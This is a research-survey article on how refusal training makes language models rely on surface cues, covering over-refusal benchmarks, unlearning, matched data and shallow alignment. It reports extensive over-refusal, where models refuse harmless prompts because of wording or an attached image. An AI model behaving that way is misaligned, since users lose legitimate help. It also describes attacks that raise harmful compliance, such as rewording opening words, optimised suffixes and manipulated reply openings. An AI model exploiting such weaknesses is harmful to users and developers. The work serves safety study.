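# Training objectives that change which cues a language model uses in safety decisions

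## What does it mean for a safety decision to rely on a surface cue?

Companies that offer large language models as assistants train them to refuse harmful requests. Much of this training uses examples that pair a request with the reply the model should give. The examples do not always state why a request should be refused, so a model can fit them either by tracking what the request would bring about or by tracking a surface cue, such as a word or format that happened to accompany refusals in the training data. Both approaches give the same answer on ordinary requests, but they give different answers when someone puts a harmful request in unusual words or a harmless one in alarming words. Researchers have tried to control which approach a model learns by adding terms to its training objective, the number that training makes as small as possible.

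A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer of the model, every token has a hidden state, a vector of numbers that the next layer updates. Attention heads do part of this updating, and each head computes how much a token should draw on the tokens before it. Developers first train the model on a huge body of text. They usually follow this with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example prompts paired with the replies the model should give. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual loss as cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the true next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.98 gives a loss of 0.02.

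### Intent and wording

A surface cue is a word, phrase, position or format that can change without changing whether the request is harmful. Harmful intent lies in what the request asks for, read in context. The two are easy to confuse because harmful requests tend to contain harmful-sounding words. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants to know how to kill a Python process, meaning a running program. Replacing "Python process" with "person" would make the request harmful without changing the verb. The verb alone therefore can't show whether a request is harmful, though it may be an excellent predictor of harm in training data with many harmful prompts. A correlation that holds in the training data but not in general is called a spurious correlation.

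A model that relies on a surface cue makes two kinds of error. It misses harmful requests that lack the cue, and it refuses harmless requests that contain it, which is called over-refusal.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for both errors, refusing safe prompts and complying with unsafe ones. It contains 250 safe prompts that use the vocabulary of unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe prompts made by editing the safe ones as little as possible. Meta's Llama 2, running with its original system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts that put violent wording in a plainly safe setting, such as a video game. Mistral 7B, without a safety prompt, refused almost none of the safe prompts, but it also complied with even the most unsafe ones. Scoring only the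 safe prompts would have ranked it first. These 2023 rates are out of date, but testing for both errors is still useful because a result on one means little without the other.

Röttger and colleagues attributed refusals of harmless requests to oversensitivity to particular words. Later work looks for the cause in the training examples. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) examines harmless wording that becomes a "refusal trigger", and *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) examines the stock refusal statements in the training replies.

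### The ancestry in image and text classification

Neural networks relied on surface cues before chat assistants existed. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. One image classifier recognised cows on grass but failed on cows at the beach. Another detected pneumonia in X-rays partly by identifying the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and using that hospital's pneumonia rate. The language model BERT scored above chance at picking the right line of argument by detecting the word "not".

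Testing a model on data that resembles its training data does not reveal that it relies on a surface cue. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the picture. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than guessing once the shapes moved. Cross-entropy is partly responsible, because it drives little further learning once a simple predictor works. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli et al., 2023) showed that this can happen even when the data contain a feature that predicts the label perfectly. The model in the paper still relied on the shortcut and fitted the remaining training examples by overfitting. Its final training loss was around 10⁻⁹, so more training to lower the loss would not have helped.

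One remedy is to stop averaging over examples. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, sorted training data into groups by label and cue, such as waterbirds photographed on land, and minimised the loss of whichever group was doing worst:

minimise over the model's parameters: max over groups g of (average loss on group g)

The text task was to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and the cue was a negation word such as "never". Standard training got 82.5% right on average and 65.7% in the worst group. Worst-group training alone raised worst-group accuracy only to 66.4%, because a large network can memorise every training example and so drive every group's training loss close to zero. It also needed something to limit memorisation. With early stopping, it reached 77.7% in the worst group, against 66.0% for standard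 training stopped early, though average accuracy was about a point lower. The method also needs someone to know the cue in advance and label it.

Another remedy is to penalise a model for relying on cues known to be irrelevant. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) let an annotator mark the parts of an input that should not matter, then penalised the model in proportion to how strongly small changes in those parts would affect its output. Their loss added this weighted penalty to a term for correct answers and an ordinary penalty on large network parameters. They tested the method on handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner, whose shade indicated the digit in training but was random in testing. The penalty raised test accuracy from 55% to about 96%, the level the same network reached on digits without patches.

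### The general form of the loss

The terms that safety researchers have since tried mostly follow the same pattern:

total loss = main loss + λ₁ · (auxiliary loss 1) + … + λₖ · (auxiliary loss k)

The main loss is usually cross-entropy on the desired replies. Each auxiliary loss shapes how the model reaches its answer, and each λ sets that term's weight. The usual way to choose λ is to try several values and keep the one with the best accuracy on held-out data, but Ross and colleagues pointed out that this will favor the wrong value if the held-out data contains the same misleading cue. They set λ so that the two main terms were roughly equal in size. When λ was far larger, the model did no better than guessing.

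An auxiliary term can act at several points between the request and the reply. It can change which reply tokens count in training and by how much, which matters because safety training tends to change mainly the first few words of a reply (shallow alignment). It can hide part of the input, so that the model must produce the right reply without wording it would otherwise depend on, though strictly this is the main loss computed on an altered prompt. It can add a small classifier that predicts something from the hidden states, such as the kind of harm involved, and whose errors feed back into the model. A penalty can also limit the attention that attention heads give to certain tokens, or training can switch some heads off.

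The remaining option is to train the model to give matching outputs for two wordings of the same request. This requires a measure of how much the outputs differ, usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions p and q, the KL divergence is the sum of p · log(p/q) over all outcomes. It is zero when the distributions match and grows as they become more different, and swapping p and q generally changes its value.

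In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) trained image classifiers with an agreement term, a multiple of the KL divergence between the predictions for a picture and for an edited copy, added to the cross-entropy loss. This term can lower accuracy when the edits change the correct label. When a tenth of the edits to a set of bird photographs swapped the bird but kept the old label, accuracy in the worst group was 85.9% with the agreement term and 96.9% without it. Training a refusal policy to agree across reworded requests could cause similar damage if the rewording changes what a request means.

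### A three-input example

What follows is a toy. Three numbers stand in for a request, and no language model is this simple.

A logistic classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to get a score z (the logit), and refuses a request with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The input h is +1 if the request is harmful and −1 if it is harmless. The inputs c and d each represent a different surface cue, and are +1 if that cue is present and −1 if it is absent. The cue for c might be a certain word, and the cue for d a certain sentence format. In the training data, h, c and d always have the same value.

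Gradient descent trains the model by repeatedly moving each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The three inputs are identical in every training example, so the three weights receive identical updates and stay equal if they start at zero. If training stops when the logit on a harmful training example reaches 4, each weight is 4/3. The training loss depends only on the sum of the weights, so it would be just as low with the whole 4 on h or the whole 4 on c. The training data therefore do not favor the solution a safety team wants.

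A harmful request that lacks c now has the logit 4/3 − 4/3 + 4/3 = 4/3, so the classifier refuses it with probability 79%. The same is true of a harmful request that lacks d.

Suppose the developers know about c and add a penalty strong enough to keep the weight of c at zero. They train to the same logit of 4, and h and d each end up with a weight of 2.

| Request | Refusal probability, no penalty | Refusal probability, weight on c held at zero |
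|---|---|---|
| Harmful, both cues present | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful, c missing | 79% | 98% |
| Harmful, d missing | 79% | 50% |
| Harmful, both cues missing | 21% | 50% |
| Harmless, only c present | 21% | 2% |
| Harmless, only d present | 21% | 50% |
| Harmless, both cues present | 79% | 50% |

The penalty had its intended effect on c, and a test that varied only c would show complete success. But harmful requests without d now get through half the time, up from about one in five, because c had been making up for the missing d. Over-refusal changes in the same way. Harmless requests with c alone are now almost never refused, but those with d alone are refused much more often.

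Worst-case accuracy on harmful requests still improved, from 21% to 50%. Alavi proved that, for a linear model of this type, neutralising one more shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, though accuracy can fall in particular groups. The model decides correctly when the combined strength of the real signal and the remaining cues that point the right way exceeds that of the remaining cues that point the wrong way. It is therefore correct in every group once the real signal is stronger than all the remaining cues combined. In the toy example, h and d are equally strong after the penalty, which is why the classifier does no better than chance in the worst case.

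Real networks show the same pattern, which Li and colleagues named the Whac-A-Mole effect in 2023. Alavi trained a network to recognise waterbirds and landbirds in photographs where both the background and a watermark correlated with the label. Neutralising the background cut accuracy on pictures with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, and neutralising the watermark cut accuracy on pictures with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. But neutralising both raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 98.2%. In a harsher test on small pictures of cats and dogs with eight artificial cues, neutralising four cues lowered accuracy by 42.4 percentage points on pictures where only the other four were misleading.

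One result in those cat and dog experiments contradicted the theory. With four cues, some groups that should have been unaffected lost 8.5 points, mostly because the network was poor at recognising the animals and had relied on the cues to classify them correctly. A safety model that is poor at recognising intent would presumably also do worse without its cues.

In 2017, Ross and colleagues trained a network on tiny coloured images that two separate rules could classify. When they penalised the rule the network used by default, it switched to the other. A penalty that does not specify which cue to avoid can even increase reliance on a shortcut. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* reports synthetic experiments from 2025 in which one shortcut could replace two useful features that the developers had not identified. A penalty favouring few non-zero weights moved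 all the weight onto the shortcut, because using one input incurred a smaller penalty than using two.

### How to show reliance

A refusal relies on a surface cue if changing the cue, but not the intent, would have changed the model's answer. This is a causal claim, so the direct way to test it is to edit the request. One test changes the cue, holds the intent fixed, and measures how far the refusal rate moves. A second test changes the intent, holds the cue fixed, and checks whether the refusal rate moves as it should. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which set out a general method for testing language software, calls these invariance tests and directional expectation tests. Both are necessary because a model that refuses everything passes every invariance test.

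In the toy example, removing c from a harmful request with both cues lowers refusal by 19 points without the penalty and has no effect with it. Removing d instead lowers refusal by 19 points without the penalty and by 48 with it, and changing the intent to harmless while keeping both cues changes refusal by the same amounts. So the penalty increased reliance on both intent and d, and all three measurements are needed to see this. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, similarly criticizes most published evaluations for confirming that a model avoids a known shortcut without checking whether it now uses meaningful features.

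In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) tested whether eight open-weight models rely on surface cues when they refuse. In harmless prompts that a model had refused, they replaced one word with a synonym that had no association with harm. Refusal fell by 3 to 28 points, depending on the model. Replacing an inert word instead, as a control, changed refusal by at most 2 points, so editing the prompt does not by itself explain the drop. On harmful prompts, a similar replacement lowered refusal by 8 to 23 points. This is less clear evidence of reliance on wording than the result on harmless prompts, because the replaced word usually named the harm, a quarter of the prompts had no harmless-sounding synonym for it, and language models rather than people judged whether the meaning had survived. Some of the drop may have occurred because the request became vaguer.

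Researchers often look for evidence inside a model by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the model's hidden states whether a prompt is harmful. High accuracy shows only a correlation, so it is limited evidence that the model has a concept of harm and acts on it. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found probes with over 98% accuracy on data like their training data, but a word-counting method with no access to the hidden states did nearly as well. They also rewrote harmful prompts to remove the harm but keep the sentence structure, for example by turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. When the researchers paraphrased the same harmless content to remove the telltale phrasing, most of the errors went away.

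Even a probe that tracked harm perfectly wouldn't show that the model uses the information it detects, because information can be present in a hidden state without affecting the output. Elazar and colleagues, in *Amnesic Probing* (2020), proposed removing the information and measuring what changes. In its simplest form, the method deletes the component of the hidden state along the direction the probe reads, then runs the rest of the model as before. If behaviour stays the same, the model was probably not using that information, provided the deletion removed all of it and nothing else. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes both this method and activation patching, which copies the relevant part of the hidden state from one prompt's run into another's to see whether the output changes accordingly.

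*SafeDepth* (2026) studies models that vary the computation spent on each token. It gives a case where a model contains information that distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones, but this doesn't guarantee a refusal. A probe at layer 16 ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones 94.6% of the time. The experimenters then changed a single decision about a later layer, without changing the prompt or the model's weights. This turned a safe refusal into a harmful answer in six of the prompt and layer combinations they tried, while the refusal held in another 170.

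## Which words in a request set off or switch off a refusal?

Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Mirage* that the first word of a query can act as a cue for answering or refusing in vision-language models, which take an image and a text query and reply in text. They counted opening words in VLGuard, a widely used dataset that pairs unsafe queries with refusals and safe queries with ordinary answers. "What" opened more than 80% of the safe queries, while "share" occurred only in unsafe ones. A model can therefore lower its training loss by linking "what" with answering and "share" with refusing.

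The researchers tested the open-weight model LLaVA-v1.5-7B after supervised fine-tuning on VLGuard. Its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, was close to zero on VLGuard's own unsafe queries. Rewording each query once so that it opened with "what" raised the rate to 29%. The rate passed 50% with three rewordings and approached 90% with more. An attack counted as successful if any rewording worked, so more tries would raise the rate for any model that refuses unreliably. But paraphrases that did not open with "what" remained ineffective, which links the effect to that word.

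Safety training may not explain all of the effect. Before any safety training, the original LLaVA also gave more harmful answers when a query opened with "what". One rewording raised the rate from 64% to 74%, perhaps because it made some queries easier to answer.

Refusals of safe queries were just as easy to produce. Opening safe queries with "share" raised refusals from 4% to 92%. Blanking out "share" in such a query made a refusal less likely, and blanking out "what" in an unsafe query made a refusal more likely. Adding noise or blur to the images changed the rates by less than one percentage point, so the cue was in the text.

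A second dataset, SPA-VL, provides the best evidence that the training data, rather than the words themselves, explains these effects. "What" is also the most common opening for SPA-VL queries, but many of the queries it opens have a refusal as the preferred reply. In a LLaVA model trained on SPA-VL with reinforcement learning, opening safe queries with "what" raised refusals from 39% to 79%. The same word encouraged answers in one model and refusals in the other, although the two models' training methods also differed.

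### Unlearning without refusal labels

Chen and colleagues proposed to stop training on refusals altogether. They used machine unlearning, a family of methods for removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. Their loss has the usual two-part form:

total loss = unlearning loss on unsafe examples + γ · retention loss on harmless examples

They tried two unlearning losses. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on hidden states:

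unlearning loss = average over unsafe examples x of ‖M(x) − c·v‖²

Here M(x) is the model's hidden state at an early layer, v is a random vector and c sets its size. Training moves the hidden states of unsafe examples towards a meaningless target, which leaves later layers little from which to build a useful answer. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) acts on probabilities instead:

unlearning loss = average over unsafe examples x of −(2/β) · log σ(−β · log(π(x)/π₀(x)))

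In this formula, π(x) is the probability from the model in training, π₀(x) is the probability from the model before unlearning, and σ(z) is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). With β at 0.6, the value the researchers used, the loss on an example starts at 2.3 and falls to about 0.75 when π(x) is a tenth of π₀(x). The retention loss combines ordinary cross-entropy on harmless examples with a term that preserves the original model's behaviour on them. Without the cross-entropy, training was often unstable and sometimes ruined the model.

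The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model on VLGuard. The attack used three rewordings per query.

| Training | Attack success, original queries | Attack success, "what" openings | Refusals, safe queries | Refusals, "share" openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 64.3% | 90.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Supervised refusals | 0.2% | 55.0% | 4.5% | 91.8% |
| NPO | 2.5% | 12.9% | 2.5% | 11.7% |
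| RMU | 1.3% | 10.2% | 1.3% | 7.6% |

Unlearning lowered accuracy by less than two points on each of four ordinary image-question tests. It clearly weakened the link between opening words and refusals, but attack success still rose to between 10% and 13%, possibly because someone must still sort the training queries into unsafe and harmless groups, and the two groups still differ in their opening words.

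The low attack success rates also do not necessarily mean that the model refused. After RMU, the model refused only 5% of the unsafe queries in their original wording and answered 94% with irrelevant text. NPO produced roughly equal shares of refusals and irrelevant replies. The researchers had another model judge harmfulness by checking whether a reply was detailed, well organised and relevant, so a vague or badly written harmful answer could pass as safe. The over-refusal figures count only refusals, so they would miss any harmless "share" queries that the model answered with irrelevant text after RMU.

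The paper also reports a different kind of attack, which adds a string of optimised tokens to the query. It succeeded 5.5% of the time against supervised refusals and 2.3% against RMU. The researchers optimised the string on the original LLaVA and did not re-optimise it against the defended models, so the attack was not adaptive. They tested no model larger than 13 billion parameters.

### The harmless parts of harmful requests

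Most of the wording in a harmful request would be harmless elsewhere. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue and colleagues tested whether models learn to refuse that wording too. They had the language model GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful training request, then write a new request that kept those events and dropped the harm. For example, a request about breaking into a locked filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening a filing cabinet and retrieving documents legally and securely. If GPT-4o would not answer the new request, the researchers discarded it and tried again.

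They called the resulting harmless requests refusal triggers. GPT-4o then rewrote each one at three levels. The first level changed the phrasing but kept every entity, event and action, the second could drop one of them, and the third could drop any number. At the third level, the filing-cabinet request became a question about safely obtaining documents from an office.

The training loss had a safety weight α between 0 and 1:

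loss = α · (loss on harmful requests paired with refusals) + (1 − α) · (loss on harmless requests paired with answers)

Xue and colleagues applied it to Llama3-Uncensored, a version of Meta's Llama 3 that rarely refuses. With α at 1, the training data contained no harmless examples, and the model refused at least 96% of the triggers at every level. This is weak evidence about triggers because a model trained only to refuse may refuse almost anything, so the results at α = 0.2 are more useful.

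| Harmless request | Refused before fine-tuning | Refused after fine-tuning, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original trigger | 3.6% | 71.4% |
| Level 1, same content rephrased | 3.2% | 70.6% |
| Level 2, up to one element dropped | 3.2% | 64.3% |
| Level 3, any number dropped | 2.0% | 45.4% |

Rephrasing alone barely changed the refusal rate, but removing parts of the content lowered it, so the model had linked refusal to something closer to a topic or situation than to exact words. A filter for particular words would miss such a cue. The third level is also vaguer than the others, which might lower refusals for reasons unrelated to its distance from the training data.

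The researchers looked for the same pattern in hidden states. They fine-tuned Llama 2 to refuse, gave it harmless queries from a dialogue dataset called Koala, and compared the hidden state at the end of each query with those of the triggers. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular, and averaged it over the layers from the 15th onwards. Queries the model refused were more similar to their nearest triggers than queries it answered, for both the nearest 5 and the nearest 20. This is a correlation, since the researchers did not alter the hidden states to see whether the refusals would change.

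### Stock phrases in the training replies

The wording of safety-training replies can make a model rely more on the wording of requests. Kim and Kim showed this in *Refuse without Refusal* by splitting each reply into a stock refusal statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and a rationale explaining what is wrong with the request. They fine-tuned four base models with no earlier instruction training on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. Only the replies to the harmful requests differed between versions.

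Llama-3.1-8B complied with 39% of the safe prompts in XSTest when the replies contained both the statement and the rationale, 48% with the statement alone, and 71% with the rationale alone. Removing the statement left compliance with harmful requests at 2% on one test set and raised it from 2% to 6% on another. On four benchmarks that include attempts to bypass safety training, average harmful compliance was 20% with the rationale alone and 21% with both parts. Removing the statement therefore corrected many false refusals with little loss of safety. Rationales that named the requested action raised XSTest compliance further, to 80%, compared with 66% for rationales that referred only to "this kind of behavior".

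Cutting the rationale to one sentence, about as long as the refusal statement, kept most of the benefit, so reply length doesn't explain the difference. The fixed form of the statement seems to matter more. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every rationale, XSTest compliance fell from 71% to 44%, although the phrase has nothing to do with safety. Using 15 different refusal statements in place of the usual ones gave 55%. Presumably the model learns to associate a fixed, easily predicted opening with whatever harmful requests have in common, including alarming words.

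Their most direct test changed the link between one word and refusal in the training data. They chose five words (drug, kill, money, steal and shoot) and trained five versions of the model on the same 256 harmful requests. In each version, only the replies to requests containing one chosen word, roughly 51 of them, began with a refusal statement. They then tested the versions on 50 harmless prompts for each word. Each version complied with prompts containing its chosen word 6 to 16.5 percentage points less often than the other four versions did on average. The low end is a difference of about three prompts. The test is still valuable because the training requests stayed the same while the replies changed, which shows that the replies can make a model rely on a word.

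Kim and Kim also removed words from harmless prompts one at a time and measured how much each removal changed the model's uncertainty about its first output token. They inspected the results by hand for 79 XSTest prompts. In the model trained with refusal statements, the influential words were isolated risky words in 61% of prompts and words with little content in 30%. In the model trained on rationales alone, the influential words were meaningful parts of the request in 99% of prompts.

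Stock phrases can also mislead guard models, which are separate classifiers that label prompts or replies as harmful or harmless. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports that inserting a refusal phrase into a harmful reply can change a guard model's label to harmless.

### Scoring every word

These experiments test cues that researchers already suspect. Zhang and colleagues instead measured the effect of single words across a whole vocabulary. They combined 96 prompts with 24 word pairs, each with a harm word and a neutral word of similar length. For every combination, they added each word separately to the end of the prompt, recorded the hidden state just before the model's reply, and subtracted the neutral word's state from the harm word's. They averaged the differences to get a direction in hidden-state space.

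They tested whether this direction affects behaviour by changing the hidden states directly. In all eight models, moving the states along the direction increased refusals, and moving them the opposite way reduced them. Random directions of the same size had little effect. This is stronger evidence than the similarity between refused queries and triggers.

Each word's score is the average distance it moves the hidden state along the direction when added to a prompt. Zhang and colleagues scored 71,583 words this way for Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, and built a table of scores for each of the other seven models. They tested 40 words on new prompts. The rank correlation between the words' scores and their effects on refusal ranged from 0.54 to 0.96, where 1 means the two orderings are identical.

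The researchers added one unrelated harm word to the end of each of 130 harmful prompts that all eight models answered at least some of the time. Refusals rose by 10 to 49 points, depending on the model. Refusing these prompts is correct, but a safety test that counted the extra refusals would score the models higher for responding to an irrelevant word.

Adding the ten highest-scoring words to 20 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused raised its refusal rate by 37 percentage points more than adding neutral words did. This result is harder to interpret because in nearly all of the refusals the model treated the added word as part of the request, so it may have been responding to a real change in the request's meaning.

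The scores also show that the relevant cues are hard to list in advance. The researchers picked 24 words in six categories, such as educational and professional terms, that they expected to make a request sound acceptable, but no category lowered refusals. The tables also differed between models. Rank correlations between Qwen3.5-4B's table and the others ranged from 0.36 to 0.76, though 60 words were in the top 1% for all eight models. The difficulty of listing cues is a problem for methods such as worst-group training, which need someone to name the cue first.

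In Qwen3.5-4B, harm words affected the model's decision even though the position just before the reply gave them no more attention than their neutral counterparts. Direct attention to the harm word accounted for about 1% of the movement along the direction, while feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, produced 73%. A penalty on attention to alarming words might therefore do little in this model, but only 8 of its 32 layers use standard attention, so other designs may behave differently.

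### How much depends on meaning?

Zhang and colleagues found that refusals fell by 3 to 28 points after they swapped one word for a synonym in harmless prompts, but many of the swaps changed the prompt's meaning at least slightly. They asked two language models that had not helped write the synonyms whether each edited prompt still made the same request. One accepted 61% of the edits and the other 79%. In a later experiment, which used the word scores to choose both the word and its replacement, the same models accepted only 33% and 53%.

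The effect remained but was smaller when the researchers kept only edits that both judges accepted. In the original experiment, refusals fell by 2 to 16 points on harmless prompts and by 1 to 10 points on harmful ones, where some of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The models therefore depend on wording, but less than the unfiltered figures suggest.

In a separate test, *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) sorted prompts by whether they were harmful and whether they contained alarming words, then fitted a logistic regression. Harmful content multiplied the odds of refusal by about 167 (coefficient 5.12), and alarming wording multiplied them by about 9 (coefficient 2.20). Harm therefore affected this model's refusals much more than wording did, though the effect of wording was still substantial.

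### When the cue is an attached image

The format of a request can matter even when its words stay the same. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, gave four commercially hosted models the same text with and without a blank white image attached. They used the same image for every prompt, so it contained no information about any particular request.

The harmless prompts came from OR-Bench, a benchmark of about 80,000 automatically generated prompts that look harmful but are not. It covers ten categories and includes a subset of roughly 1,300 difficult prompts, along with a separate set of harmful prompts to catch models that simply answer everything. On 100 of the difficult ones, the blank image had these effects:

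| Model | Refused without image | Refused with blank image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 63% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16% | 13% |

Refusals of plainly neutral instructions rose by at most two points in three of the four models. The image mainly affected harmless requests that already sounded risky. The researchers later found that the 100 prompts covered only two of OR-Bench's ten categories. They repeated the test with 300 prompts from all ten, and the additional refusals were spread across topics.

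Some models refused more often with one uninformative image than with another. People may attach images more often to risky requests, which would justify some extra caution, but that caution should apply equally to any two uninformative images. In Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a black image produced 22 points more refusals than a white one. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, an image with unrelated content produced 28 points more than a blank image of the same size, though it made almost no difference in GPT-4o mini. Telling the three affected models to ignore the image removed only 6 to 12 points of the increase.

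The blank image itself hardly changed how often Gemini 2.5 Flash refused, but text about attachments did. With no image present, an instruction to respond to the text raised the refusal rate from 14% to 24%, and mentioning an attached file raised it to 40%.

The researchers checked whether a longer input could explain the effect in Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight model whose refusal rate on harmless prompts rose by 28 to 32 percentage points with the blank image. When they added filler text with the same number of tokens as the image, the refusal rate did not rise above its normal level. They ran the model themselves with no separate safety filter, so a provider's filter can't explain the result either.

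On OR-Bench's harmful prompts, the image lowered attack success from 18% to zero in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 5 or 6 points in GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In Pixtral 12B, however, the same kind of image raised attack success from 48% to 81%. The image is a poor safety signal because it makes some models more cautious and others less so. It did not significantly change how often three open-weight models, including Pixtral, refused harmless prompts. Zhang, Feng and colleagues observed only inputs and outputs, so they could not tell whether the models had learned this cue during safety training or earlier.

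### What matched data achieves with the ordinary loss

If a model links harmless wording with refusal because that wording appears only beside refusals in its training data, the simplest remedy is to train it on the same wording beside helpful answers. This requires new examples but no new term in the loss. Xue and colleagues did this by using their refusal triggers as the harmless half of the training data. They compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a standard fine-tuning dataset.

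| Test of Llama3-Uncensored | Before safety training | With generic data | With matched data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, Koala dialogue | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Refusals, GSM8K school mathematics | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Refusals, SQL database queries | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Refusals, difficult OR-Bench prompts | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Attack success, SorryBench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| Attack success, HEx-PHI | 84.6% | 0% | 2.1% |

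The matched data removed nearly all the false refusals in mathematics and database work, and a large share of those elsewhere. According to the paper's text, refusals fell below their level before safety training, but its table shows that they stayed above that level on every harmless test of this model. The matched data also made the model less safe than generic data did, with higher attack success on SorryBench and HEx-PHI, two sets of harmful requests. This difference was larger with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning. Under reinforcement learning, SorryBench attack success was 25% with matched data and 8% with generic data.

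A model trained on 22,000 generic harmless instructions refused 96% of school mathematics problems, which is odd because other training recipes produce much milder over-refusal. Kim and Kim's models saw only about a thousand Alpaca instructions and still answered a good share of the safe prompts that sound harmful. The model trained on generic data may therefore be an unusually weak baseline, and the gain from matching may be smaller in a better-tuned system.

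A further experiment gives better evidence that the match itself matters, because the rewrites it used came from the same source and differed mainly in how closely they resembled the harmful requests. Xue and colleagues replaced the triggers in the training data with their own second-level and third-level rewrites. Refusals on Koala rose from 21% to 55% and 60%, close to the 57% with generic data, while SorryBench attack success fell from 8% to about 4%. Dropping even one element removed most of the benefit.

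The scoring method limits the precision of these results. The researchers looked for stock refusal phrases and counted any reply to a harmful request without one as a successful attack. An irrelevant reply would therefore count as a success, as would a refusal that explained the danger without apologising, which is the kind Kim and Kim's models learned to give. A harmful answer that began with an apology would count as a refusal.

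*Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses pairs of requests about the same event or institution, one asking for a factual explanation and the other for persuasive material, so the model can't separate them by topic alone. Adding these pairs sharply reduced false refusals near the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable requests, while refusal of the target harmful requests stayed high.

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) matches prompts by format, giving its harmless prompts the role-play and hypothetical framings common in attempts to bypass safety training. The model writes four replies to each prompt, and the method keeps one that is not a refusal as a training example. An 8-billion-parameter model produced a usable reply for 91% of the prompts, so this kind of matched data can be made without people writing the answers.

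Given these results, a new training objective should have to beat ordinary fine-tuning on matched examples as well as on generic data. If it beats only the latter, it may just be making up for poorly matched examples. However, matching has the same basic weakness as penalising a known cue, because it breaks the links that the new examples cover and may leave others in place. For example, if every example is text, the model may still respond to whether an image is attached.

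Most of these training experiments used small models, and over-refusal has changed in the strongest recent systems. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the 2026 frontier models it tested now answer most prompts in the older over-refusal benchmarks, which it describes as nearly saturated. On difficult OR-Bench prompts, a separate input classifier blocked 17.4% of requests to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 before they reached the model, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Retraining the model would affect only the 6.2%.

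Harmless prompts on specialist subjects can still produce very high refusal rates. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests biological research prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 refused the harmless ones 91.7% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused them 41.7% of the time. The harmless group contained only 12 prompts, each tried five times. These refusals could reflect a developer's deliberate policy of caution about biology as a whole, as well as reliance on particular words.

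## Why does safety training mostly change the first words of a reply, and can it reach further?

The opening of a model's own reply can act as a surface cue. Text that begins "I cannot" usually continues as a refusal, so a model can behave safely on most tests by learning a few opening words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) called safety training that mainly changes a model's behaviour over those words shallow alignment. They tested Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, so their figures are dated, but most later work on the problem builds on their experiments.

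### How much a refusal opening achieves

On the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues then tested the base model, Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training. When it wrote the whole reply itself, 68.6% of its replies were harmful. When they started the reply for it with one of five refusal openings, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, and "I apologize, but I cannot" worked best. For the base version of Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to as low as 1.0%. These models had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training needed to teach them little more than how to start one.

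To test whether safety training had changed only the first words of a reply, the researchers gave the base model and the chat model the same requests, each paired with a harmful reply. At each position in the reply, they computed the KL divergence between the two models' next-token predictions. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later, so once a harmful reply was under way, the chat model predicted the next token much as the base model did.

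This measure counts every difference between the two models, including differences of style. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline in Llama 3.1 8B, from about 1.8 at the start of a reply to about 0.5 later. But when they listed the tokens that a base model favoured more than its aligned version did, most were punctuation, formatting and common words. The measure also leaves out anything before the reply, such as a safety signal in the chat-template tokens between the request and the reply.

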